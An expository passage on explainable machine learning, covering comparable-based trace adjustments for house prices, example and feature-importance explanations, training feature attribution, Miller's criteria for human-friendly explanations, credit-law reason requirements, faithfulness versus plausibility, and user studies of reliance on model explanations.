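A method can choose training examples by their similarity, weight or effect, but it always shows the user whole instances. Suppose one example is a house of 83 square metres near a park that sold for 255. The subject house is three square metres smaller, and the example does not show how much that should take off the price. Feature scores separate out the effect of size, but a score of 45 is hard to judge without a particular house for comparison, and many methods use an average over the whole table as the reference instead.

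*Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models* (Adhikari, 2018) reports comments from people who had seen explanations of predicted house values. Bars showing each feature's importance left them unsure what value of a feature would change the prediction, while tables of similar houses left them unsure which features mattered.

### Adjusting a known case step by step

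Property valuers have long dealt with the first gap by finding comparables, similar properties with known prices, and adjusting each price for how the comparable differs from the property being valued. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns this practice into an explanation method. It changes a comparable's feature values one at a time until they match those of the property being valued, and estimates how much the model's output changes at each step. Adding these changes to the comparable's known price gives an adjusted price. The method then averages the adjusted prices of several comparables, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

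In the example that Zhang and colleagues used to train their study participants, the first comparable sold for $600,000 and differs from the subject in three features. Prices are in thousands of dollars:

| Step | Change to the comparable | Effect | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | 600.0 |
| 1 | living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −76.8 | 523.2 |
| 2 | condition from 3 to 4 | +2.8 | 525.9 |
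| 3 | distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +44.8 | 570.7 |

(The sums are off by 0.1 in places because of rounding.) A second comparable sold for 710, and its adjusted price is 662.3. The similarity weights are 46% and 54%, so the estimate for the subject is

0.46 · 570.7 + 0.54 · 662.3 = 620.2

A reader can question each step separately. Losing 270 square feet could plausibly lower the price by $76,800, but it is hard to believe that being 0.05 miles closer to downtown adds $44,800. A plain list of similar houses would not have revealed this implausible step.

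The steps, which together form a trace, only approximate the model. The model predicts 554.4 for the first comparable and 504.6 for the subject, a fall of 49.8, but the three steps add up to a fall of only about 29. If a trace matched the model f exactly, the result would be

adjusted price = f(subject) + [known price − f(comparable)]

where the bracket is the model's error on the comparable. The house-price formula shows how this works. It predicts 257.5 for the 83-square-metre house that sold for 255, and shrinking that house to 80 square metres lowers the prediction by 7.5, so the adjusted price is 247.5. For the 78-square-metre house that sold for 246, the formula predicts 245, and two more square metres add 5, which gives 251. The sale prices were 9 apart and the adjusted prices are only 3.5 apart.

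One participant in an early study by Zhang and colleagues felt more confident because the adjusted prices were close together. This confidence is partly justified, since close agreement means the model made similar errors on the comparables. But the adjusted prices are not independent valuations, because each includes the same prediction for the subject.

### Choosing the path

The Shapley value averages over all orders of changing the features, but a trace has to follow one order. The steps from the 60-square-metre house without a park to the subject are 40 and 40 if size changes first, and 30 and 50 if the park changes first.

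Zhang and colleagues represent the path as a chain of straight segments between hypothetical houses, and fit it by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties. To see how the goals trade off on the house-price data, they kept the weight for faithfulness at 1 and raised the others in turn:

| Goal | What the penalty measures | Effect of a larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | gap between the trace and the model's predictions | kept fixed |
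| Sparsity | total change in feature values between neighbouring steps | fewer adjustments |
| Disjointness | the most times that any one feature changes | fewer adjustments |
| Monotonicity | reversals in a feature's value or in the price | almost none |
| Evenness | variation in the size of the price steps | more equal steps |

Raising any of the last four weights made the trace less faithful. Zhang and colleagues chose 10 for sparsity and disjointness, above which the trace became little simpler or lost too much faithfulness, and 1 for monotonicity and evenness. In the example above, the price still falls and then rises along the trace.

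For the 60-square-metre house, we would change size first if we prefer even steps, because that order makes the steps equal. The 40 attributed to the park is therefore partly a result of this preference.

### How well the adjustments worked

Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, each of which includes an estimate for the subject:

- Comparables only: a similarity-weighted average of the known values.
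- Linear regression: a linear model fitted to the comparables.
- Linear adjustments: each comparable's value, adjusted with the slopes of a LIME model fitted near it.
- Trace adjustments: the step-by-step method.

They first tested these without human participants, on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. Trace adjustments came closest to the true values and to the model's predictions, and gave the narrowest range of adjusted values. On house prices, linear regression did about as badly as unadjusted comparables. This is unsurprising, because the house data had six features, and many different linear models fit so few comparables equally well. In the early study, a participant noticed that a regression gave a lot of weight to the education of someone with 25 years of work experience.

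The main study had 330 online participants. Each saw one kind of explanation and estimated either house prices or salaries, with one to four comparables per case. After four practice cases with feedback, for each new case they gave a range they were 90% confident contained the actual value. The midpoint served as their estimate and the width as a measure of their uncertainty.

Participants with trace adjustments had lower errors and gave narrower ranges than those with the other explanations. The other three groups did not differ significantly. Linear adjustments did no better than no adjustments, so adjusting the comparables was not enough to help people.

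Errors fell when participants had two comparables instead of one, changed little with a third, and rose with a fourth. In the tests without people, more comparables had made the estimates more accurate, so the fourth probably gave participants more information than they could handle. Ratings of ease of use did not differ between the explanations.

These results show that trace adjustments helped people estimate real prices and salaries, which is different from understanding the model. Every participant could see the estimate their explanation produced, so people shown a more accurate estimate could give a more accurate answer by copying it. The early study, in which 25 university students thought aloud while using the explanations, showed signs of this. One student checked only whether the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the displayed price. Another became convinced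 after a few practice cases and felt too "lazy" to keep opening the steps. Comparison with a group that saw only the final estimate from the traces would have shown how much the steps contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five real-estate professionals, who liked changing one feature at a time, which matched their own practice, but didn't insist on all five goals. One accepted changing a feature several times if that showed a curved effect, and another said a very large adjustment means the comparable isn't similar enough. They disagreed about the hypothetical houses along the path. One, who often struggled to find enough comparables, welcomed them as extra reference points. Another objected that they "lack real market prices", so basing the next adjustment on them could add uncertainty.

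The objection is right if the aim is to value a property. The 910-square-foot house in condition 3 from the first step above is hypothetical, and its price of 523.2 comes from one real sale and an approximation of the model. A hypothetical house is less of a problem for explaining the model, because anyone with access to the model can run it on that house and check the step. An interface should make clear which prices are real, as the professionals asked.

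### Similar cases shown with feature importance

A simpler way to join the two forms is to show them side by side. Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, do this for models that sort instances into two classes, such as houses of high and low value. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the training instance closest to the subject that the model puts in the other class.
2. Take the training instances of each class that are closest to this one, and fit a linear model that separates the classes.
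3. Use the linear model's coefficients to score the importance of each feature and to measure which instances are similar to the subject.
4. Show the importance scores as bars, next to tables of the five most similar instances from each class.

The bars and the examples thus come from the same approximation of the model, but both measures have weaknesses. A feature's importance is the size of its coefficient times its value, so it depends on where the feature's scale begins, a problem that Staniak and Biecek pointed out. In an example from Adhikari's thesis, the most important feature value is a construction year of 1989.

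The distance between the subject z and another instance t is

b(t) = |w·t − w·z| · ‖t − z‖

where w is the list of coefficients. The first factor is the difference in the linear model's scores, and the second is the ordinary distance. If the scores are equal, the distance is zero however different the instances are. In the earlier price-band example, a park is worth 18 square metres at the boundary. A 98-square-metre house without a park would then be a perfect match for the subject, ahead of the 78-square-metre house near a park. Adhikari's thesis adds two similar terms instead of multiplying them, which avoids this.

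Adhikari and colleagues checked how well their linear models imitated the original models in 36 combinations of dataset and model. For models with linear boundaries, LIME was significantly better in 11 of 18 combinations. For the other models, LEAFAGE was better in 5 of 18.

They then asked people to imagine that they were looking for a house and had a program that rated each one as high or low in value. Of 114 participants, 86 passed the attention checks. Each saw ten predictions with each kind of explanation, and after each one had to say how the program would rate another, similar house. The 860 answers for each kind were:

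| Explanation | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 722 | 89 | 49 |
| Feature importance | 620 | 173 | 67 |
| Examples | 759 | 88 | 13 |
| Both | 736 | 101 | 23 |

Feature importance alone led to significantly fewer correct answers than any alternative, including no explanation. The differences between the other three were not significant. Participants gave nearly the same number of wrong answers with examples as with no explanation, and the small gain in correct answers came from fewer people saying they did not know.

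The test was probably too easy to show much benefit, since people got 84% right without any explanation. It also used only one way of scoring importance, and people might have done better with scores that did not depend on the scale.

Participants rated examples higher than bar charts of feature importance for transparency, sufficient information, fit with their own reasoning, and confidence. Adding the charts to the examples did not raise these ratings significantly. Some participants liked having both, but others felt overwhelmed or looked at one and ignored the other. Readers who see the two side by side must connect them themselves, whereas a trace gives an amount for each difference between a particular comparable and the subject.

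### The part of a training example that mattered

The same gap exists for training examples chosen by their influence. A developer may learn that a long film review affected a prediction without learning which of its words were responsible. Training feature attribution scores the training example's features instead of the subject's.

For some models this division can be exact. In linear regression, each example weight can be split further among that training instance's features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) illustrates this with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. In its example, only one training instance has a nonzero value for the second feature. If the subject's only nonzero feature is also the second, the whole prediction comes from that instance's second feature.

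For neural networks, the method needs a score S for how much a training example matters to the subject and a way to attribute S to the example's features. Bacha and George use the cosine of loss gradients as S, which Hanawa and colleagues recommended, and then compute how S changes with each pixel of the training image. The resulting map depends on the subject. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the subject was a picture of a person and the dog when the subject was a picture of a dog. Influence functions gave less satisfactory maps.

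To test the maps, they took 50 test images from CIFAR-10 and, for each, the 20 most helpful images from a set that the network had not trained on. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on these altered images for a single step. When they kept the highest-scoring 20% of pixels, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20%, it rose by 0.083. The advantage was no longer clear when they kept 70%. The maps therefore find pixels that matter for one further training step, but the test doesn't show what would have happened if those pixels had been missing throughout training.

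Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, had earlier used the approach on text to find words that predict a label only because of how the data was collected. In film reviews, for instance, a rating such as "8/10" can reveal the label. For reviews with a rating, Integrated Gradients ranked a number among the top five words in 78% of cases. The best combined method did so in 99% of cases, but other combined methods did so in only about half, so the result depends heavily on which methods are combined.

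They also planted such clues in film reviews, for example by inserting certain neutral adjectives into positive reviews only. Nine graduate students then tried to identify the clues from explanations of the model's mistakes:

| Explanation | Clues identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Feature scores for the subject | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
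| Influential reviews with important words marked | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Students who saw whole reviews mostly gave up early. With only nine participants, the difference between the last two rows is uncertain, but the poor result for unmarked reviews is striking. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that the combined method has the known problems of both its parts, and they advise testing any suspected clue by changing it and running the model again.

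Training feature attribution has a clearer advantage when the problem is something the subject lacks. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights important regions of the subject, mainly highlighted the sheep because there was no square to highlight. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square. A feature attribution with one of these images as its reference could probably have revealed the same problem, but the developer would first have needed a reason to choose that image.

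## What makes an explanation easy for people to follow

Adding information to an explanation does not always help the reader. In the studies above, students who saw whole training reviews mostly gave up, and some people who saw bars and examples together ignored one of the two. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. Molnar's chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* condenses the survey into criteria for machine learning. By these criteria, a good explanation is contrastive, selected, social, focused on the abnormal, truthful, consistent with the listener's prior beliefs, and general and probable. Most of the evidence concerns everyday events, such as accidents and illnesses, rather than model predictions.

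### Contrast

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Suppose Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

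An explanation of why a model chose one label over another can be much shorter than a complete explanation. In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods. A complete explanation of why it labelled a picture "spider" would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger, but an explanation of why it chose "spider" over "beetle" only needs the eight legs. People seem to explain categories in this way. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second picked out the ones that set the categories apart. However, Van Bouwel and Weber argue that not every why-question involves a contrast. In their view, people ask for contrasts when something has surprised them, but a curious person may simply want an unbroken causal story.

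For feature scores, the foil is the reference, so whoever presents the scores should state the reference and choose one that matches the question. Lipton adds that the fact and foil should have largely similar histories, because otherwise the differences that matter are hard to see. For the subject house, this favours using the 70-square-metre house near a park as the reference, since it is in the lower price band and differs in only one feature. A set of examples provides a foil only if it includes a case with a different outcome, so the two similar houses that sold for 246 and 255 do not provide one.

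When the person names no foil, Miller suggests using the normal case. A patient with a positive glaucoma result could see a comparison with typical patients who do not have the disease, such as prototypes of the other class. An explanation can have a foil even if it doesn't state one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that LIME's foil is the whole collection of perturbed copies of the input. For a text, many of these copies are strings of words that nobody would write, so readers are unlikely to guess what the text is being compared with.

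### Selection and conversation

A few paragraphs about a fatal car accident can contain more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the death, as the psychologist Denis Hilton showed by drawing the causal chain. But people asked to explain the accident name only one or two causes.

Lipton argued that when people choose which causes to cite in an explanation, they prefer necessary ones. Suppose a certain temperature makes a beetle's wings grow long if the beetle has either of two mutations. The temperature is then a better explanation than either mutation, because long wings require that temperature but don't require any particular one of the mutations. Shapley values are consistent with this preference. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, and a beetle that has both mutations is compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, the temperature scores 2/3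 and each mutation 1/6.

Molnar's advice to give one to three reasons is easy to follow with feature scores, but the scores shown then don't add up to the gap. Showing the total of the omitted scores would fix this. With examples, following the advice means choosing a few that differ from each other, as AIDE does.

Which causes an explanation should include also depends on the listener. Hilton treats an explanation as a turn in a conversation, which follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk. Speakers should say what they believe, say as much as necessary, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. They therefore leave out what the listener already knows. "Because of faulty seals" is a good explanation of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, while "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere" is a poor one because everyone takes the oxygen for granted, even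 though it was certainly a cause, and a more certain one than the seals.

A suitable reference can do this automatically. When a buyer compares two houses near the same park, the park scores 0. Explanations that use examples can do the same by drawing cases from a setting the reader knows. The listener's task also matters. In an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues, participants preferred kinds of explanation that suited their assigned task, such as sorting organisms or finding the causes of the organisms' traits. Miller also expects people to need fewer explanations as they learn how a system behaves, so explaining every prediction may become a distraction.

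### Abnormal causes

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version of the story he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "If only". They changed the route more often if they had read about the unusual route, and the time more often if they had read about the early departure. Other participants, who were asked to imagine themselves as relatives of the truck's driver, more often changed something the driver had done.

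Molnar retells an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko that shows how this affects the explanation of a prediction. Students pass a course by giving a presentation, but if the teacher chooses to ask them additional questions, they must also answer those correctly. An unprepared student is questioned and fails. Molnar would attribute the failure to the lack of preparation if the teacher questions almost everyone, but to the teacher's decision to ask questions if the teacher rarely does so.

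To compare this judgement with Shapley values, assume that half the students prepare, regardless of whether they will get questions. Prepared students pass the questions 90% of the time and unprepared ones 10% of the time. A model that has learned these rates predicts a pass chance of 0.1 for the student. With the whole population as the reference, the calculation is:

| | Teacher questions 95% | Teacher questions 2% |
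|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance | 0.525 | 0.990 |
| Chance if only the questions are known | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Chance if only the lack of preparation is known | 0.145 | 0.982 |
| Chance if both are known | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Score for the questions | −0.035 | −0.686 |
| Score for not preparing | −0.390 | −0.204 |

In the strict class, for example, the score for the questions, averaged over both orders, is ½·[(0.5 − 0.525) + (0.1 − 0.145)] = −0.035. In general, if the teacher questions a share q of the students, the score for the questions is −0.7·(1 − q) and the score for not preparing is −0.2·(1 + q). The two scores are equal when q is about 56%.

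The student, the model's prediction and the exam rules are the same in both classes. The credit shifts to the rare cause because the reference is the population, and in the strict class nearly everyone gets questions. When the reference is a single classmate, how often the teacher asks questions makes no difference. Compared with an unprepared friend who got no questions, the student's whole shortfall of 0.9 comes from the questions. Compared with a prepared classmate who also got questions, the whole shortfall of 0.8 comes from not preparing.

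The population reference thus matches Molnar's judgement, but that judgement is a personal intuition, not a survey result, and what people count as abnormal depends on more than frequency. Kahneman and Tversky noted that when their participants imagined a different outcome, they did not simply change the least probable event. Girotto and colleagues told people about Mr Bianchi, who came home too late to save his wife. Traffic and other accidental events had delayed him, and so had his decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly changed the decision, whether or not it was unusual for him. McCloy and Byrne found that people were also more likely to change socially inappropriate actions, such as stopping for a burger, than appropriate ones.

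These findings imply that many people would blame the student even in the lenient class, because preparing was expected and under the student's control. Shapley values contain no information about control or social norms. A developer who wants an explanation to reflect them has to record which features are a person's own choices and show those first. Miller suggests something similar for features that represent intentional actions.

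When an explanation scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, Molnar recommends mentioning an abnormal feature that affected the prediction, even if normal features contributed as much. In his example, an expensive house has two balconies, which may be the best explanation of its price even if the good neighbourhood contributed equally. If an explanation instead lists the most similar houses, and they also have two balconies, the reader can't tell from them that a second balcony is rare. The explanation should therefore include a typical house for comparison.

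### Truth, prior beliefs and generality

Hilton's discussion of Challenger implies that an explanation should be true or likely, but that the most certain cause is not always the best one to mention. True statistical statements can also be unsatisfying explanations. In Miller's example, a student asks why they got only 50% on an exam, and the teacher replies that most students scored around 50%, which tells the student nothing about the reason. A list of similar houses that sold for about 250 has the same defect on its own, because it shows that the prediction fits a pattern but not what produces the pattern.

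Molnar also requires an explanation to hold in similar cases. If an explanation attributes one house's higher price to a second balcony, a second balcony should also raise the price of comparable houses. In the house-price formula, "the park adds 40" is true at 80 square metres, but at 60 square metres a park adds only 30. A feature score doesn't show the range of cases in which it holds, so whoever presents the score should state that range. Nearby examples can help to show it, provided the model's prediction appears next to each recorded price.

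According to Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, people accept explanations that fit their other beliefs, and among those they prefer ones that cite fewer causes and explain more events. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested these two preferences with a story about Cheryl, who was gaining weight and felt tired and nauseous. She might have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, or she might be pregnant. Participants preferred pregnancy, which explained all three symptoms with a single cause.

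This preference could reflect probability, since three separate misfortunes rarely happen together. Tania Lombrozo therefore told participants how common each disease was and made the combination of separate causes more likely than the single cause. The preference for one cause weakened, but people chose the combination only when it was much more likely. A one-reason explanation may therefore convince people even when the evidence favours a longer one.

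Molnar proposes measuring generality by support, which is the share of instances an explanation applies to. Feature scores for one subject have no support because they describe a single comparison. A rule derived from the model, such as "Houses of at least 72 square metres near a park are in the upper band", has support because it applies to every such house in the table. Among explanations that use examples, prototypes are the most general because each one represents many instances.

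### Where the criteria conflict

A short explanation leaves things out, and readers may fill the gaps wrongly. Kulesza and colleagues, whose work Miller summarises, studied this with a program that recommended songs, varying how correct the explanations were and how many causes they included. Participants understood the program best when explanations were both correct and complete, but these took more effort to read. Correct explanations that left out causes were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification. Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are correct and complete but don't overwhelm the reader, though these aims compete.

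Molnar recommends giving up brevity when someone needs every factor, as in debugging or when the law demands it. A developer looking for a feature the model should not use has to look past the top three, because that feature may rank fourth. Many small scores can also add up to more than a large one. If a model has one feature with a score of 30 and twenty related ones with a score of 2 each, a list of the largest scores would miss a combined contribution of 40. Long lists of examples can be useful too. To find labelling errors, a developer can sort and search the 566 compounds behind a forest's prediction, although no customer would want to read them.

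Generality conflicts with abnormality because an abnormal cause, by definition, applies to few cases. Many houses are expensive because they are big, but hardly any are expensive because they have two balconies. Molnar thinks an explanation should give the abnormal cause if there is one. That seems right for someone who wants to know what is special about this house, but a buyer who wants to learn how the model values houses in general learns more from being told about its size.

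The conflict between truth and prior beliefs is harder to resolve. If a model predicts lower prices for a few houses as their size increases, most readers would distrust an accurate explanation of this. Developers can constrain the model so that the predicted price never falls as size rises, though this may make its predictions less accurate. This keeps the explanation true, whereas changing only the explanation would make it more agreeable but false. Developers can also support a surprising explanation with training examples. The word "fit", for instance, seemed an odd sign of a negative review until the reviews showed why.

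### What the law requires

American credit law has dealt with several of these conflicts since long before SHAP existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons. As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule, it is not enough to cite internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adds these details:

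- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal one.
- The lender must name a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with the age of a car.
- The lender need not say how a factor counted. "Length of residence" is acceptable, without adding that it was too short.

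The commentary favours short lists, but treats truth as more important than agreement with prior beliefs. The applicant learns less from the last point than from a feature score, because the score's sign at least shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

The CFPB also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons, which differ in their reference. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who passed or only just passed the threshold, more exactly those at or slightly above the minimum score. Or it can use the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant needs 80 points and has 55:

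| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the threshold | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 55 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The largest shortfall is 15 points for income when the comparison is with those just above the threshold, and 25 points for payment history when it is with all applicants. Because the total is a plain sum, these shortfalls are also the Shapley values for each reference. Both notices would comply with the rule, but a rejected applicant wants to know what separated them from someone who got the loan, and the first comparison comes closer to showing that. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but it doesn't specify how to divide the effect of interacting factors.

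The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. One had stated that lenders using artificial intelligence could not rely on the checklist in the official sample forms if the reasons listed there were not specific and accurate. The withdrawal removed an interpretation, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains in Regulation B and its commentary. A lender must also name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to the denial, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

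Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct errors. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that state rules extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection. Four reasons are easier to understand than all the data, but applicants need to see the data to find a wrong entry.

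The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The court required a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result.

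The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. Neither EU law requires a particular method, such as SHAP, or a set number of reasons.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation can meet most of Miller's criteria and still misdescribe the model. It might be short, contrast the prediction with the right alternative and agree with what the reader believes, yet cite a feature that the model did not use. Miller allows that persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, if the aim is to create trust.

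Jacovi and Goldberg reject the aim of making explanations convincing. They use the term plausibility for how convincing an explanation is, whether or not it is faithful, and argue that plausibility is the explainer's goal. The person asking wants to understand the decision and does not need to be persuaded that it was right. The difference matters most when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation reveals the mistake, while one designed to convince makes it harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the convincing explanation of a mistake to a lie, and consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem.

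They also argue that faithfulness, as researchers had defined it, is not enough. Their case study is a kind of text classifier in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers regarded the highlights as faithful because the predictor received no other words. But the selector can make the decision first and encode it in its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of a text for one category and the end for another. The predictor still receives the highlighted words, but their meaning plays no part in the decision.

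Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to guess the classifier's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. It was right 69% of the time for one classifier of film reviews and 54% of the time for another, compared with 50% for random guessing. These results do not prove that the predictors used the positions, since positions could be related to the decision for other reasons, but they show that the design does not rule it out.

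A selector can also highlight an acceptable reason for an outcome that depends on an embarrassing one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector chooses "negative" because of the word "Iran", then highlights only "disappointed". The predictor does base its prediction on "disappointed", which readers find reasonable, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the outcome.

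Their diagnosis is that people read intentions into an explanation. Someone who sees highlighted words may assume that the model first summarised the text and then decided, or that it decided and then looked for evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if the model's actual process matches what people assume from it. Their solution reverses the order of the steps:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
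2. The selector highlights some of the words.
3. The system checks that the predictor gives the same answer for the highlighted words alone.

The highlights are now evidence for a decision the model has already made, so the selector cannot influence that decision. This design also doesn't reduce accuracy. By contrast, three older designs made 13% to 22% more errors than comparable classifiers that read the full text, on one set of film reviews from the website IMDB.

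The check guarantees only that the highlighted words support the decision. They need not be the words that mattered most, so highlighting only "nice" might pass the check for a positive review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore have the user pick another category, called a foil, and some words that seem to support it. The system then finds the smallest addition to those words that brings back the model's original answer. In one case, a model classified a business story about Siemens phones as science and technology. It would have classified the story correctly without the headline, and any one of three words in the headline was enough to cause the error.

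*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) accepts the danger but narrows the requirement to the interpretation someone gives the evidence. It holds that only an interpretation can be aligned or misaligned, since evidence has no meaning by itself. On this view, the scores of 45 and 35 for the house are evidence. "Removing the park would lower the prediction by 35" is a false interpretation, because the prediction would fall by 40. The distinction helps find where an explanation went wrong, but designers are still responsible for common misreadings. If most readers misinterpret a bar chart in the same way, the designers should change its label.

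Miller's criteria are worth keeping, but they should be applied only after an explanation has been judged faithful. Faithful explanations of the same prediction can differ in their foil, length and wording, and the criteria can help people choose among them.

### What people prefer when they see several explanations

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people like the contrastive and selective explanations that Miller's survey favours. They surveyed 839 US adults online in 2022 and analysed the answers of 698. Each participant read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a driving app that predicted a late arrival, a good or bad medical diagnosis, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of the decision:

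| Explanation | Comparison | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | all causes |
| Counterfactual | the person in a hypothetical situation | few causes |
| Contrast with others | someone with the opposite outcome | few causes |
| Contrast over time | the person's own past, with the opposite outcome | few causes |
| Brief similar case | someone with the same outcome | few causes |
| Full similar case | someone with the same outcome | all causes |

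Participants ranked the explanations by how sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy they were, and by overall preference. The complete explanation came first on every measure, and the brief similar case came last. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but said it improved their understanding the most.

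The ranking changed with the scenario. For the refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual, which gave the income and employment that would have got them the loan, and the contrast with a successful applicant. For the late arrival, a comparison with an earlier trip without snow did about as well as the complete explanation, and for the bad diagnosis, a comparison with a person who was not at risk did too. These results fit the idea that people want a contrast when an outcome is unwelcome and they may be able to change it, although the scenarios differed in many ways.

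People also disagreed about comparisons. In their written comments, 13 participants disliked all comparisons, and 14 objected to comparisons with other people in general. Another 14 disliked comparisons with people similar to them, while 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people. Always showing similar cases would therefore please some users and annoy others.

Participants with more education also tended to find the complete explanation more understandable. Ahn and colleagues reported weak links from age and gender to decision-making style, and from style to how motivated and able people felt to deal with an explanation. The standardised coefficients for these links were between about 0.07 and 0.19, where 0 means no link. The strongest influence on people's ratings was how much an explanation seemed to improve their understanding, which is unsurprising because one of the ratings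 measured nearly the same thing.

In comments that reflected their prior beliefs, 135 participants said they liked or disliked an explanation because of the features it mentioned. For the loan, several were sure that the real reason must be income or employment. Others considered demographic features such as age, gender and marital status irrelevant, and some worried about profiling. If a model used a person's age, people would like the explanation more if it left age out, but it would be less faithful to the model and would hide what the person has most reason to challenge.

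The results suggest that brevity and contrast don't always make an explanation better, but they don't refute Miller's account of how people explain things. The "complete" explanation covered only the features in a short scenario, far fewer than the hundreds a real model may use. Participants also saw all six explanations together, which may have made the short ones seem incomplete. And the study assumed that every explanation was accurate and measured how well people thought they understood it, without testing whether they did.

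## How well people understand and decide with each kind of explanation

People can like an explanation without understanding the model or deciding any better. What a study finds therefore depends on which of these it measures:

| Measure | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Preference | rate how much they like, trust or understand the explanation |
| Prediction of the model | guess what the model will output |
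| Fault finding | say what is wrong with a model, or pick the better of two |
| Decision accuracy | make the decision themselves, with the model's help |
| Appropriate reliance | follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |

People can become more accurate with a model's help without relying on it appropriately. Suppose an estate agent sorts 100 houses into price bands and gets 65 right alone, while a model gets 80 right. If the agent follows every prediction, they also get 80 right, but they copy all 20 of the model's mistakes, which is overreliance. To get more than 80 right, the agent has to correct some of those mistakes and still follow the model on nearly all the other houses. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either alone.

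### When the measures disagree

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed how far these measures can diverge. Their participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI misjudged 6 of the 24 meals. Each judgement came with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The list resembles a feature attribution but has no scores.

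In the first experiment, 183 people used the explanations to predict the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals.

In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation in turn. This time, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar with both explanations.

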